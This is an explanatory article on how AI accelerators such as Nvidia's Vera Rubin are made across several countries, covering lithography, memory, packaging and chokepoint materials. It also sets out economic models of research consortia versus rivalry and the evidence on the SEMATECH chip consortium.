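# International coordination of AI hardware research and supply chains

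## How is an AI chip made, and which countries do each step?

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. No country can make the best accelerators alone. A Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's designs on Dutch machines that contain German mirrors. South Korean firms supply most of the memory, and the base under the chips contains a film that comes almost entirely from one Japanese food company. International coordination of AI hardware means joint efforts by firms and governments to manage this division of labour in research, factories or trade rules.

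Nvidia's current platform, Vera Rubin, is a useful example because a single Rubin GPU goes through most of the important steps in making an AI chip. The platform began shipping in volume in the company's third quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026. Nvidia sells it as a rack, a cabinet of servers that works as one computer. According to Nvidia, each rack contains 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) and networking chips, and more than 350 factories in 30 countries help produce the platform.

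### Design, wafers and chemicals

Engineers first specify how much arithmetic the chip will do per second, how much memory it will have and how much power it will use. They then write the chip's logic as code, which design software turns into a layout of billions of transistors. The software also checks that signals arrive on time and produces the patterns that the factory will print. Three suppliers dominate this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group.

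Designers also license ready-made parts. The Vera CPU uses the instruction set (the list of basic commands that software can give a processor) of Arm, a British company majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 6*, a Korean guide to the platform, other chips in the rack also use Arm designs, and a processor from Nvidia's American rival AMD runs the network switches.

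Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its layouts to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan are the largest wafer makers, and most of the rest come from GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea. Japanese firms such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuit patterns on the wafer.

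### How a machine prints a pattern

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on wafers. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field, compares the machine to a projector in *Lithography principles*. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and focus it on a wafer coated with photoresist. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Light changes the chemistry of the photoresist, so a developing liquid can wash away part of it and leave the pattern behind. Other tools etch the bare areas or deposit new material there, and the cycle starts again with another mask. A leading chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. The big suppliers of etching and deposition tools are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. KLA, another American firm, leads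 in inspection.

ASML gives the formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ accounts for the rest of the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* gives a numerical aperture of 1.35 for the best DUV machines, which are called "immersion" machines because they project the light through a layer of water between lens and wafer. The formula then gives a minimum feature size of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its standard machines collect far less light, with an aperture of 0.33, but the minimum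 still falls to about 10 nanometres. Real machines come fairly close to the calculated minimum. eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*, a reseller's catalogue page, lists 13 nanometres for the standard model and 8 for the newer "High NA" model, which has an aperture of 0.55.

A chipmaker without EUV can get below 36 nanometres by splitting one layer across several DUV exposures, each with its own mask. But every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance that the patterns will not line up, which lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. EUV matters for the most advanced chips mostly because it can print in one exposure a layer that would need several with DUV.

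Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and give it a label such as "3 nanometres". They use the 13-nanometre EUV machines for their 7, 5 and 3 nanometre nodes, so the label is a name and not a measurement. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more densely, but it allows only rough comparisons between companies.

Most materials absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of the lenses found in a DUV machine. Each mirror loses about 30 per cent of the light, according to van Gerven in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. At that rate, ten reflections would let through less than 3 per cent. The mask must also be a mirror. Any particle on its surface prints as a defect, according to *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* from IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

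ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, which took decades of research in several countries to develop. It does not make the hardest parts itself. TRUMPF builds the laser that generates the light, and Zeiss makes the optics; both companies are German. ASML assembles the machine, which weighs 180 tonnes and has more than 100,000 parts. It sold only 17 EUV systems, the whole world's supply, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu (*Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében*, 2026). In the quarter before, it sold 86 new lithography systems of all kinds (ASML, 2026). In DUV, ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan, though only Nikon rivals it in immersion machines.

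### Making the processor and its memory

TSMC of Taiwan makes the Rubin GPU. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin platform uses TSMC's 5 and 3 nanometre processes. Each GPU has two large dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPUs enter production*. Each die is about as big as a lithography machine can expose at once, so Nvidia joins two instead of ordering a larger one.

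Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, gives TSMC 75 per cent of the pure-foundry market in the third quarter of 2026. Samsung of South Korea had 6 per cent, SMIC of mainland China 5, UMC of Taiwan 4 and GlobalFoundries of the United States 3. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent for the second quarter, close to Counterpoint's 73. Competition looks a bit more open at the newest node, 2 nanometres. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Samsung and the American firm Intel had 2-nanometre chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first such device. Those chips were processors for phones and laptops, though, and their early release does not show that either firm has spare capacity for accelerators.

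High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a processor spends waiting for data. The manufacturer stacks thin chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connects them vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor, where thousands of short wires can carry data at the same time. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of the current generation, HBM4, or about 20.7 terabytes per rack. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Nvidia asked its suppliers for speeds well above the industry standard. The firm expected the first shipments to fall somewhat short of Nvidia's target of 22 terabytes per second.

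Three companies supply almost all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 per cent for SK hynix of South Korea, 33 per cent for Samsung, also of South Korea, and 18 per cent for Micron of the United States. The order may since have changed. In *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, 권 (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the investment bank Bernstein put Samsung ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export statistics, so the figures should be treated with some caution. They are consistent with TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), which reports that Samsung finished validating its HBM4 first while SK hynix had delays. SemiAnalysis considered Micron effectively excluded from supplying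 HBM for Rubin. If that is right, the only suppliers for this accelerator are the two South Korean companies.

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 9 per cent of the overall DRAM market in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026). Counterpoint's HBM market-share figures include no Chinese firm.

### Packaging and server assembly

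Advanced packaging joins processor and memory chips closely enough that they work as one device. TSMC calls its method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". The GPU dies and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. The interposer goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spaces the connections widely enough for an ordinary circuit board.

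Packaging used to be the cheap part of the business, but its volumes are now comparable to those of chipmaking. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's monthly targets as 165,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 125,000 wafers of CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology. Nvidia also buys packaging from Amkor, an American company, and from SPIL in Taiwan. Nvidia's substrate suppliers include Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea.

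Nearly all high-end substrates use the same insulating film, so where the film is used roughly shows where they are made. GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*, a market-research summary, estimates that Taiwan uses 42 per cent of the film, Japan 27, mainland China 14 and South Korea 11.

After testing, manufacturers mount the packages on boards, put the boards into trays and the trays into racks, and add power supplies, cooling and cables. Taiwanese companies (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Pegatron and Inventec) lead this step too. Nvidia says more than a million components for its Vera Rubin racks come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites. Some of these firms also assemble servers in other countries, and assembly is probably the easiest step to move.

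Governments deal with one another as countries, so it helps to sort the same firms by home country.

| Home country | What its firms contribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator design, design software, etching, deposition and inspection tools, some memory, logic and packaging | Nvidia, Synopsys, Applied Materials, Micron, Intel, Amkor |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge manufacturing, packaging, substrates, server assembly | TSMC, SPIL, Kinsus, Foxconn |
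| South Korea | HBM, some leading-edge manufacturing, substrates | SK hynix, Samsung |
| Japan | Wafers, photoresist, packaging materials, DUV lithography and other tools | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Ajinomoto, Nikon, Tokyo Electron |
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV lithography | ASML |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for EUV, wafers | Zeiss, TRUMPF, Siltronic |
| United Kingdom | Licensed processor designs | Arm |
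| China (mainland) | Foundry services, DRAM | SMIC, CXMT |

Some chip companies manufacture outside their home country. Micron, an American company, makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and Taiwan's TSMC has a plant in Arizona. A government may therefore have legal power over a company whose factories are abroad, or have factories on its territory that belong to a foreign company.

### Why a share of sales is a poor guide to dependence

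A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that losing them stops production elsewhere. The amount of money in a step is a very poor guide to whether it is a chokepoint.

The substrate of a large AI package contains T-glass, a glass cloth that barely expands when heated. It keeps the package from warping, which happens when the substrate expands much more than the silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* credits one Japanese company, Nittobo, with roughly 90 per cent of world supply. Nittobo's entire electronic-materials segment had sales of ¥40.9 billion ($266 million) in 2025. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that rate, it takes in the Nittobo segment's annual sales in under six hours. Although the T-glass market is small, the material is hard to make. Production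 needs special furnaces that run at 1,600 to 1,700°C, and would-be competitors in Taiwan and China still have poor yields.

Ajinomoto, the seasoning company, developed the insulating film used in the same substrate, called ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film). TrendForce reports that Ajinomoto has more than 95 per cent of the world market for the ABF used in GPU and CPU substrates. It puts sales in the business segment built around the film at ¥100.7 billion for the year to March 2026, or about $650 million at the exchange rate above. That equals about thirteen hours of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* estimates that one advanced AI chip uses roughly ten times as much ABF as a PC chip.

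Even a large market share can mislead, because it depends on how the analyst defines the market. TSMC has 75 per cent of pure-foundry sales. IDC's wider definition also includes packaging houses and companies such as Intel that manufacture their own chips, and by that definition Zeng expects TSMC's share to reach 44 per cent in 2026. Neither figure shows whether a customer with a finished 3-nanometre design could have it made elsewhere this year. No other foundry could make Rubin this year, because a design for one foundry's process needs extensive rework before another can manufacture it.

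Measuring dependence on a supplier therefore requires knowing how long it would take to replace that supplier and how long stocks would last. Nittobo's 90 per cent share is alarming over six months but less so over six years, because a competitor might learn to spin the yarn in that time. Sales figures show neither of these durations, and companies rarely publish their stocks.

### Three things to coordinate

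"Cooperation on chips" can mean cooperation on research, production capacity or rules on who may buy chips. These work quite differently, but people often treat them as the same thing.

Research produces knowledge, such as a better mirror coating, a new transistor shape or a way to bond dies. Several companies can use the same result, so partners can avoid paying for the same experiment twice, though a partner may also be a rival. Much of this knowledge becomes useful only after someone has tried it on real wafers. That happens on a pilot line, a small production line for testing new processes and tools before mass production.

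A wafer that goes to Nvidia cannot also go to AMD, and new production capacity is slow to build. Kinsus, for example, has agreed to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level, with a target date of the third quarter of 2028. Companies arrange capacity through contracts like this one, while governments use subsidies, stockpiles and sometimes pressure.

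Governments restrict who may buy mostly through export controls, which require government permission to sell listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Which governments' permission matters depends on where the suppliers are. Only one company, which is Dutch, sells EUV machines, so a buyer refused by the Dutch government has no other supplier. Immersion DUV machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, and etching tools come from the United States, Japan and elsewhere. If one government refuses a sale of these tools and another allows it, the buyer may switch suppliers.

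The same EUV machine can be a product of shared research, part of a manufacturer's production capacity and an item on an export control list. Several governments are generous in one of these areas and strict in another.

The map does not show whether companies and countries learn faster when they pool research or when they race, whether so much dependence between countries speeds up AI hardware or holds it back, or how quickly a country can rebuild a link after losing it. It also does not show why governments find it so hard to agree on research, subsidies, supply and export controls if the countries in the table need one another this much, or what a closer arrangement would look like, among allies or between them and China.

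## When does pooling research beat competing, in theory?

Pooling research can make companies learn faster or slower, and economic theory is fairly clear about when to expect each. Most of the theory concerns companies that sell the same product, so it only partly fits the chip industry, where a company's research partner is often its supplier or customer.

### Knowledge that leaks

A spillover is the benefit that one firm's or country's knowledge gives to others who did not pay for it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gives the example of a laboratory whose elaborate tests show that some metal withstands high heat. Anyone who then uses the metal at high temperatures benefits from the tests, as does a researcher who gets the idea of testing chemically related metals. Patents protect only some of this knowledge. Using it tends to reveal it,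 and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

Arrow expected private firms to do too little research because a firm that pays for research gets only part of the benefit. He also pointed out that existing knowledge costs very little to pass on, so ideally everyone would have it free. Patents and secrecy help firms recover the cost of research, but they do so by restricting its use. A research consortium, in which several firms and often governments fund and share research, seems to avoid this problem. The firms that would have benefited anyway share the cost, and all of them can use the results.

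### Duplication, and why some of it is useful

Rivals also tend to try the same things. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2022) models two firms that face many possible projects, only one of which will work. Every project is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to try. Both firms try the cheap projects, only one firm tries each of the more expensive ones, and neither tries the most expensive. With ten projects, both firms might try the same four, and each might try one more that the other doesn't. They would pay for ten attempts but cover six projects, for a 60 per cent chance of success.

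A joint venture drops the four repeated projects. It can keep the savings or spend them on a seventh project, depending on how hard its members compete. Members all get the innovation and still compete with one another, so none gains the lead that a firm innovating alone would. If improving together is worth more to a firm than keeping its rival from catching up, the joint venture always searches more widely than the separate firms would. If competition is stronger than that, it searches more widely only when borrowing is expensive and the combined budgets could pay for every project the firms would have covered between them.

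Under strong competition, a joint venture that raises the chance of success never spends more than the separate firms did. So a fall in research spending after firms team up does not prove that they are learning less. This complicates any test of the theory on SEMATECH, the American chip consortium whose effects Irwin and Klenow estimated in *High Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996).

When nobody knows which approach will work, though, some overlap is worth paying for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the US Air Force had most reason to pay for parallel projects when it wanted a large advance, did not know which alternative was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. By that test, five teams working on photoresists are easier to justify than five companies building rival EUV machines.

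Competing firms make parallel attempts without a planner, but they may choose approaches that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, study races in which the winner takes the whole reward, as with a patent. Suppose a solution is worth 100, a tie splits the prize, and each approach has an even chance of working. Two firms that try the same approach succeed or fail together, so each can expect 25. If one switches to an unrelated approach, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which adds 25 to their combined expected reward. The firm that switches gets only half of this gain, and the other half goes to its rival, which now ties less often. If the unfamiliar approach costs an extra 15, the firm will not switch, even though switching would make the two firms better off in total.

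Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that rival firms choose projects that are too similar, and that racing makes them take too much risk and move too fast. They take too much risk because a close second earns no more than a distant one, so a firm loses little if a gamble leaves it further behind. They move too fast because each firm wants to be the one that finishes first, while everyone else benefits whichever firm it is.

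A joint venture could correct this by giving different approaches to different teams, but it could also make it worse. *Collaborative R&D*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on American experience up to the 1990s, warns of "collective myopia" when a whole industry adopts one vision early in a technology's life. It also doubts that consortia avoid much duplication, because each member still needs its own researchers to absorb and apply the shared results.

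### The standard model

The best-known model of research cooperation comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two identical firms make the same product. They first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. The price falls as their total output Q rises:

price = a − bQ

Research lowers the cost of making each unit:

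unit cost = A − x(own) − βx(rival)

Here A is the cost before any research, x is the amount of research, and β is the spillover, the fraction of each firm's improvement that also reaches its rival. Research costs γx²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

The way to solve the model is to start from the second stage. Once the research is done, each firm chooses its most profitable output, given what the other produces. This leads to

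q(own) = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x(own) + (2β − 1)x(rival)] / 3b

The effect of a rival's research on a firm depends on the sign of (2β − 1). The research lowers the firm's own costs through leaks, but it also lowers the rival's costs, which lets the rival take away sales. On balance, it helps the firm if β is above 0.5 and harms it if β is below 0.5.

A firm that sells q units earns bq² before paying for research. Acting alone, it adds research until the extra earnings equal the extra cost:

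(2/3)(2 − β)q = γx

Firms that cooperate on research but still compete for sales also count the effect on the partner's earnings, which is (2/3)(2β − 1)q. Adding the two effects gives

(2/3)(1 + β)q = γx

The firms are identical, so both choose the same x. Substituting the output formula and solving for x gives:

rivals: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

cooperators: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

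The only difference is that cooperators have (1 + β) where rivals have (2 − β). 1 + β is larger only when β exceeds 0.5, so cooperation raises research only when spillover is above that level.

The numerical example uses a = 20, A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. The last row of the table covers firms that also set their output together, as a monopoly would.

| | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
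|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 2.63 | 8.77 | 1.75 | 8.77 |
| Cooperate on research only | 1.59 | 7.94 | 3.13 | 10.42 |
| Cooperate on research and output | 1.83 | 6.10 | 3.78 | 8.40 |

When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, research is partly a way to take sales from that rival. Firms that cooperate see that much of what one gains the other loses, so they agree to do less research, and customers pay higher prices. When a lot leaks, competing firms hold back because their rivals would get most of the benefit for nothing. An agreement to cooperate removes that worry, and research rises by almost 80 per cent.

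Cooperating on research raises each firm's profit in both cases, from 12.3 to 13.2 at the low spillover and from 16.2 to 17.4 at the high one. So companies wanting to form a consortium isn't evidence that it will speed up research. Brunner and colleagues likewise find that some joint ventures are profitable for their members but make innovation less likely.

Actual spillovers may well be low. *Beat 'em or Join 'em?* (Neary and O'Sullivan, 1999) cites a review that puts β between 0.2 and 0.4, a range in which the model favours rivalry. But β varies with the kind of research and with how firms organise it. In their erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect more leakage from generic, precompetitive research (whose results rivals may agree to share before they compete on products) than from the development of a specific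 product. They also note that partners can raise β by agreement, up to 1 if they merge their laboratories. This suggests pooling early, general research and competing on product development.

The results for β = 0.8 should be treated with some caution. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, questions the model's validity for large spillovers because research then has increasing returns. In the example, one laboratory that spends 8 lowers its firm's unit cost by 2.83. Two laboratories that spend 4 each lower both firms' unit costs by 3.6, so the same money achieves more just because two firms spend it. The model adds the rival's discoveries to the firm's own as if the two laboratories never found the same thing, so it leaves out the duplication that a consortium is supposed to prevent.

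### Sharing results, fixing prices and backing champions

In *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) show that if firms share research results but each choose their own research budget, technology improves less and prices are higher than if they had worked separately. If they share results and also set their budgets together, customers and firms combined usually do better than under any other arrangement in the model.

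The 1988 formulas come from a different model but give similar results. When firms share everything (β = 1) but set their own budgets, each does 1.43 units of research and its unit costs fall by 2.86, less than the 3.16 achieved by rivals at β = 0.2. If they also set budgets jointly, each does 4 units and costs fall by 8. A consortium that requires members to share results but lets each decide how much to contribute could thus be worse than no consortium.

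*Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) finds that splitting an industry-wide research venture into competing ones can lower prices in some circumstances, and that when it does, the best number of ventures is two.

These results assume that firms that research together still compete in the market. If they collude there too, the table's last row applies. At the high spillover, they do the most research because they keep more of what it earns, but they produce less than firms that compete in both research and sales. Collusion is a real risk in this industry. Sovinsky, an economist at the University of Mannheim, found that computer and semiconductor makers became 41 per cent less likely to join research joint ventures after a change in antitrust policy, which is consistent with some of them having joined to collude.

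Governments can also help their own firm win. In 1983 the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander modelled a government that commits to a subsidy before its own firm and a foreign rival choose how much research to do. The foreign firm responds by producing less, and profits shift to the home country. Neary and O'Sullivan compare this policy with an international research joint venture, for two firms that export everything they make. They find that a subsidy fixed in advance usually serves the home country slightly better than cooperation, but cooperation is better when research is very effective and spillovers are nearly complete. When research is very effective but little of it leaks, the best policy for the home country is a subsidy large enough to keep the foreign firm out of the market.

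These results hold only if the government sticks to the subsidy it announced and other governments don't retaliate. If the champion expects a larger subsidy for doing more research, it does too much, and the country can end up worse off than under free trade. If the other government subsidises too, both countries are likely to lose. The model also counts only profits, because it assumes all the customers live abroad. That assumption fits the Netherlands, which exports nearly all its lithography machines, better than the United States, whose companies buy accelerators as well as design them.

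### Where chips differ

The 1988 model describes Samsung and SK hynix tolerably well, since they sell similar memory to the same customers, but it doesn't fit ASML and Zeiss, whose products complement each other. When Zeiss makes a better mirror, ASML can sell a better machine, and Zeiss sells more mirrors. Neither takes sales from the other, so they have no reason to agree to do less research, and planning it together should increase it even if little knowledge leaks. But ASML is the only buyer for Zeiss's EUV optics, so it could press for a lower price once Zeiss has paid for the research. A supplier that expects this will invest less unless the customer shares the cost in advance.

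TSMC, Samsung and Intel compete for foundry customers, but all three benefit when ASML's machines improve. They have good reason to pool research on the tools and materials they all buy, and much less reason to pool the process recipes that set them apart. Most models make firms choose between pooling and competing, which is artificial. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that can do both at once, and finds that each kind of research makes the other more worthwhile. In its model, joint work makes up 20 to 80 per cent of total research, and its share rises as spillovers grow.

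The assumption that firms are identical is also weak. TSMC is so far ahead of other foundries that it would probably give a partner more than it got back. The model also assumes that a firm with lower costs can expand at once and take its rival's customers, but a new chip factory takes years to build. During a shortage, when every supplier can sell all it makes, one firm's progress does its rivals little immediate harm, so cooperation should be easier. On the other hand, an HBM supplier can win or lose much of a generation's orders depending on when its memory passes the customer's tests, which makes HBM research closer to Dasgupta and Maskin's race than to a small reduction in unit costs.

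None of these models includes military rivalry. In them, a foreign firm's progress counts as a loss only if it takes sales or profits. The US or Chinese government may consider the other side's better chips a threat in themselves, and may accept slower and more expensive research at home to keep knowledge from leaking.

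## Have research consortia or rivalry done more for chip progress?

Economists have measured how research consortia and rivalry affect chipmakers. Consortia seem to have helped a little, though the evidence on the most famous one is poor. Rivalry has lowered prices a good deal, but its effect on the speed of innovation is much less certain.

### What SEMATECH did

In 1987, fourteen American companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Micron, founded SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology". Japanese firms had been taking their market share, and the US Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips. The department agreed to pay up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Members paid 1 per cent of their chip sales, within limits, and lent engineers to a shared facility in Austin, Texas, for six to 30 months. Only American-owned companies could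 join.

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) describes SEMATECH's original mission as providing a pilot manufacturing plant where members could improve their production processes. But chipmakers compete on these processes. William Spencer, who later ran SEMATECH, describes the early mistrust in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration*. One engineer told him that her company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet."

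From about 1990, SEMATECH shifted its spending toward a problem its members shared, the weakness of American equipment suppliers. Irwin and Klenow report that its spending on equipment for experiments on its own production lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. In 1991 it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million in 1989.

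Theory favours this change, but some members disliked it. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had drifted from developing advanced processes to giving cash to equipment companies. One of those companies, the American lithography machine maker GCA, closed despite a $75 million investment from SEMATECH. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

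By the mid-1990s the American chip industry led the world again, and SEMATECH got some of the credit. But the dollar had fallen, Japan had signed a trade agreement that reduced foreign competition, and microprocessors had become more important relative to memory chips. Any of these could explain much of the recovery, so economists looked for effects on SEMATECH's members in particular.

### Less duplication or less effort?

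Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members use the consortium to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to the others, because so much of the knowledge spreads to other firms. Their research spending should therefore rise, by at most the 1 per cent of sales that they contribute. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the consortium does once the research that members used to do separately, so their spending should fall.

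They work out the size of the fall from a simple formula:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

Here λ is the government's matching rate, which is 1 if it matches every dollar, and θ is the value to a member of a dollar of consortium research compared with a dollar of its own. Suppose 14 equal members each contribute 1 per cent of sales. Together they contribute 14 per cent of one member's sales, which the government's match doubles to 28 per cent. A member can then cut its own research by 28θ per cent of sales and still have the same effective research as before. After its 1 per cent contribution, its total spending falls by 28θ − 1 per cent of sales.

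For the test, Irwin and Klenow used the published accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample includes only 6 of the 14 members, because it covers only firms whose main business was semiconductors, which leaves out companies such as IBM. Members' research rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, while that of other firms rose from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. New firms may explain some of the second increase, so Irwin and Klenow estimated an equation that compares each firm with itself over time:

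research/sales = a × membership + b × last year's research/sales + firm, year and age effects

They estimated a at between −1.0 and −1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as the typical fall, they calculated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the industry's total. In their formula, a fall of that size implies a θ of about 0.09, so a dollar of SEMATECH research would be worth only 9 cents of a member's own. But because thirteen other members and the government also contributed, each dollar a member put in still replaced about $2.40 of its own research.

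Irwin and Klenow concluded that the sharing hypothesis fits better. They added that sharing doesn't justify a subsidy, because companies should be glad to save the money without one.

But spending can also fall because companies are trying less hard. Suppose two firms each spend 100 on research, and 40 of that goes on the same experiments. If they do those experiments once and share the results, their combined spending falls from 200 to 160 and they learn just as much. They might instead agree that neither will develop an expensive process that would take sales from the other. Their spending could also fall to 160, and their accounts would look the same, but they would learn less. In the duopoly model, cooperation leads to this second outcome when little research leaks between the firms.

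Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, make this objection and add that sharing research can even raise spending. Suppose each of two firms needs 60 of preliminary research and 50 of its own development to make a product that earns 100. Neither goes ahead alone, because the cost is 110. If they split the preliminary research, each pays 80 and both go ahead. Their combined spending rises from nothing to 160, even though they have avoided duplication. Flamm and Wang also reject the conclusion about subsidies, citing Arrow's point that an inventor may earn less than an invention is worth to society even if no knowledge leaks to others, because the inventor cannot charge every user the full value.

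The estimate is also shaky. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found that the published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. After they corrected this and another reporting error, one estimate of the effect on research as a share of sales was almost exactly zero, but another, which gives larger firms more weight, was still −1.5 points. Many of the 71 firms were also poor comparisons for SEMATECH's members. Ten designed chips without manufacturing them, 11 made only simple components such as single transistors, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

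When Flamm and Wang kept only the manufacturers of integrated circuits, the weighted estimate was again about −1.5 points. A firm's research budget depends partly on the previous year's, so the effect builds up over time to a/(1 − b), or about −2.3 points. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates ranged from a rise of 1.2 points to a fall of 6.5, depending on which firms they included and how they weighted them. They think SEMATECH probably did reduce its members' spending somewhat. But the figure of $300 million a year deserves very little weight.

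### Did members get their money's worth?

Research spending is a cost, so a better test would measure what the research achieved. Irwin and Klenow tried this with labour productivity, but productivity varied too much from year to year to show an effect of any plausible size. They did find that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales relative to other firms. That is several times the estimated saving on research, so something else was probably helping the members as well.

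Link, Teece and Finan took a more direct approach by asking SEMATECH's member companies what a sample of projects finished by April 1993 had been worth. They used the answers to calculate an internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the benefits would just repay the cost. The companies had never kept consistent records of the benefits, so their answers were partly guesses. When a company would not put a number on a benefit, the economists counted it as zero, which probably makes their rates of return too low. They also counted only what members gained, so the rates don't measure how much a project helped suppliers, customers or anyone else.

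Intel paid SEMATECH about $17 million a year and believed that better yields and more efficient production had saved it $200 million to $300 million by 1992, roughly three times what it had paid. But Intel was the largest American chipmaker and could influence what SEMATECH worked on. Smaller companies complained that they could not afford the fees or spare their best engineers.

The stock market provides some evidence on who else benefited. In a 1996 doctoral thesis that Flamm and Wang describe, John Horrigan looked at share prices around SEMATECH's technical announcements. Shares of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly, while shares of members that only made chips, such as Intel and AMD, hardly moved. One explanation is that competition made chipmakers pass much of the benefit on to chip buyers. Some companies outside SEMATECH also gained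 a little, which suggests that its research spread beyond its members.

Probably the best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members is that they contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. They must have thought it worth the money, but chips may not have improved faster as a result, since in the duopoly model cooperation raises profits even when it slows research.

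### A faster schedule for the whole industry

SEMATECH's biggest effect may have been on timing. In 1992 it set out to shorten the interval between nodes from three years to two. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains how chipmakers and their suppliers used a shared "roadmap" to do this. They listed the technologies each new node would need, agreed when each had to be ready, and put extra research into the ones most likely to delay the rest. This planning helps because a new lithography machine is of little use without the right photoresist and masks, and no supplier wants to finish years before the others.

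The 1994 roadmap still assumed three years between nodes, but the next node, 250 nanometres, arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap planned for two-year intervals. Over the same period, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices began to fall faster, by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999 compared with 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995. Flamm attributes about half of the late-1990s decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter interval. The shorter interval would then account for 8 to 17 per cent of the total decline. He considers this an underestimate because smaller transistors also made the chips faster.

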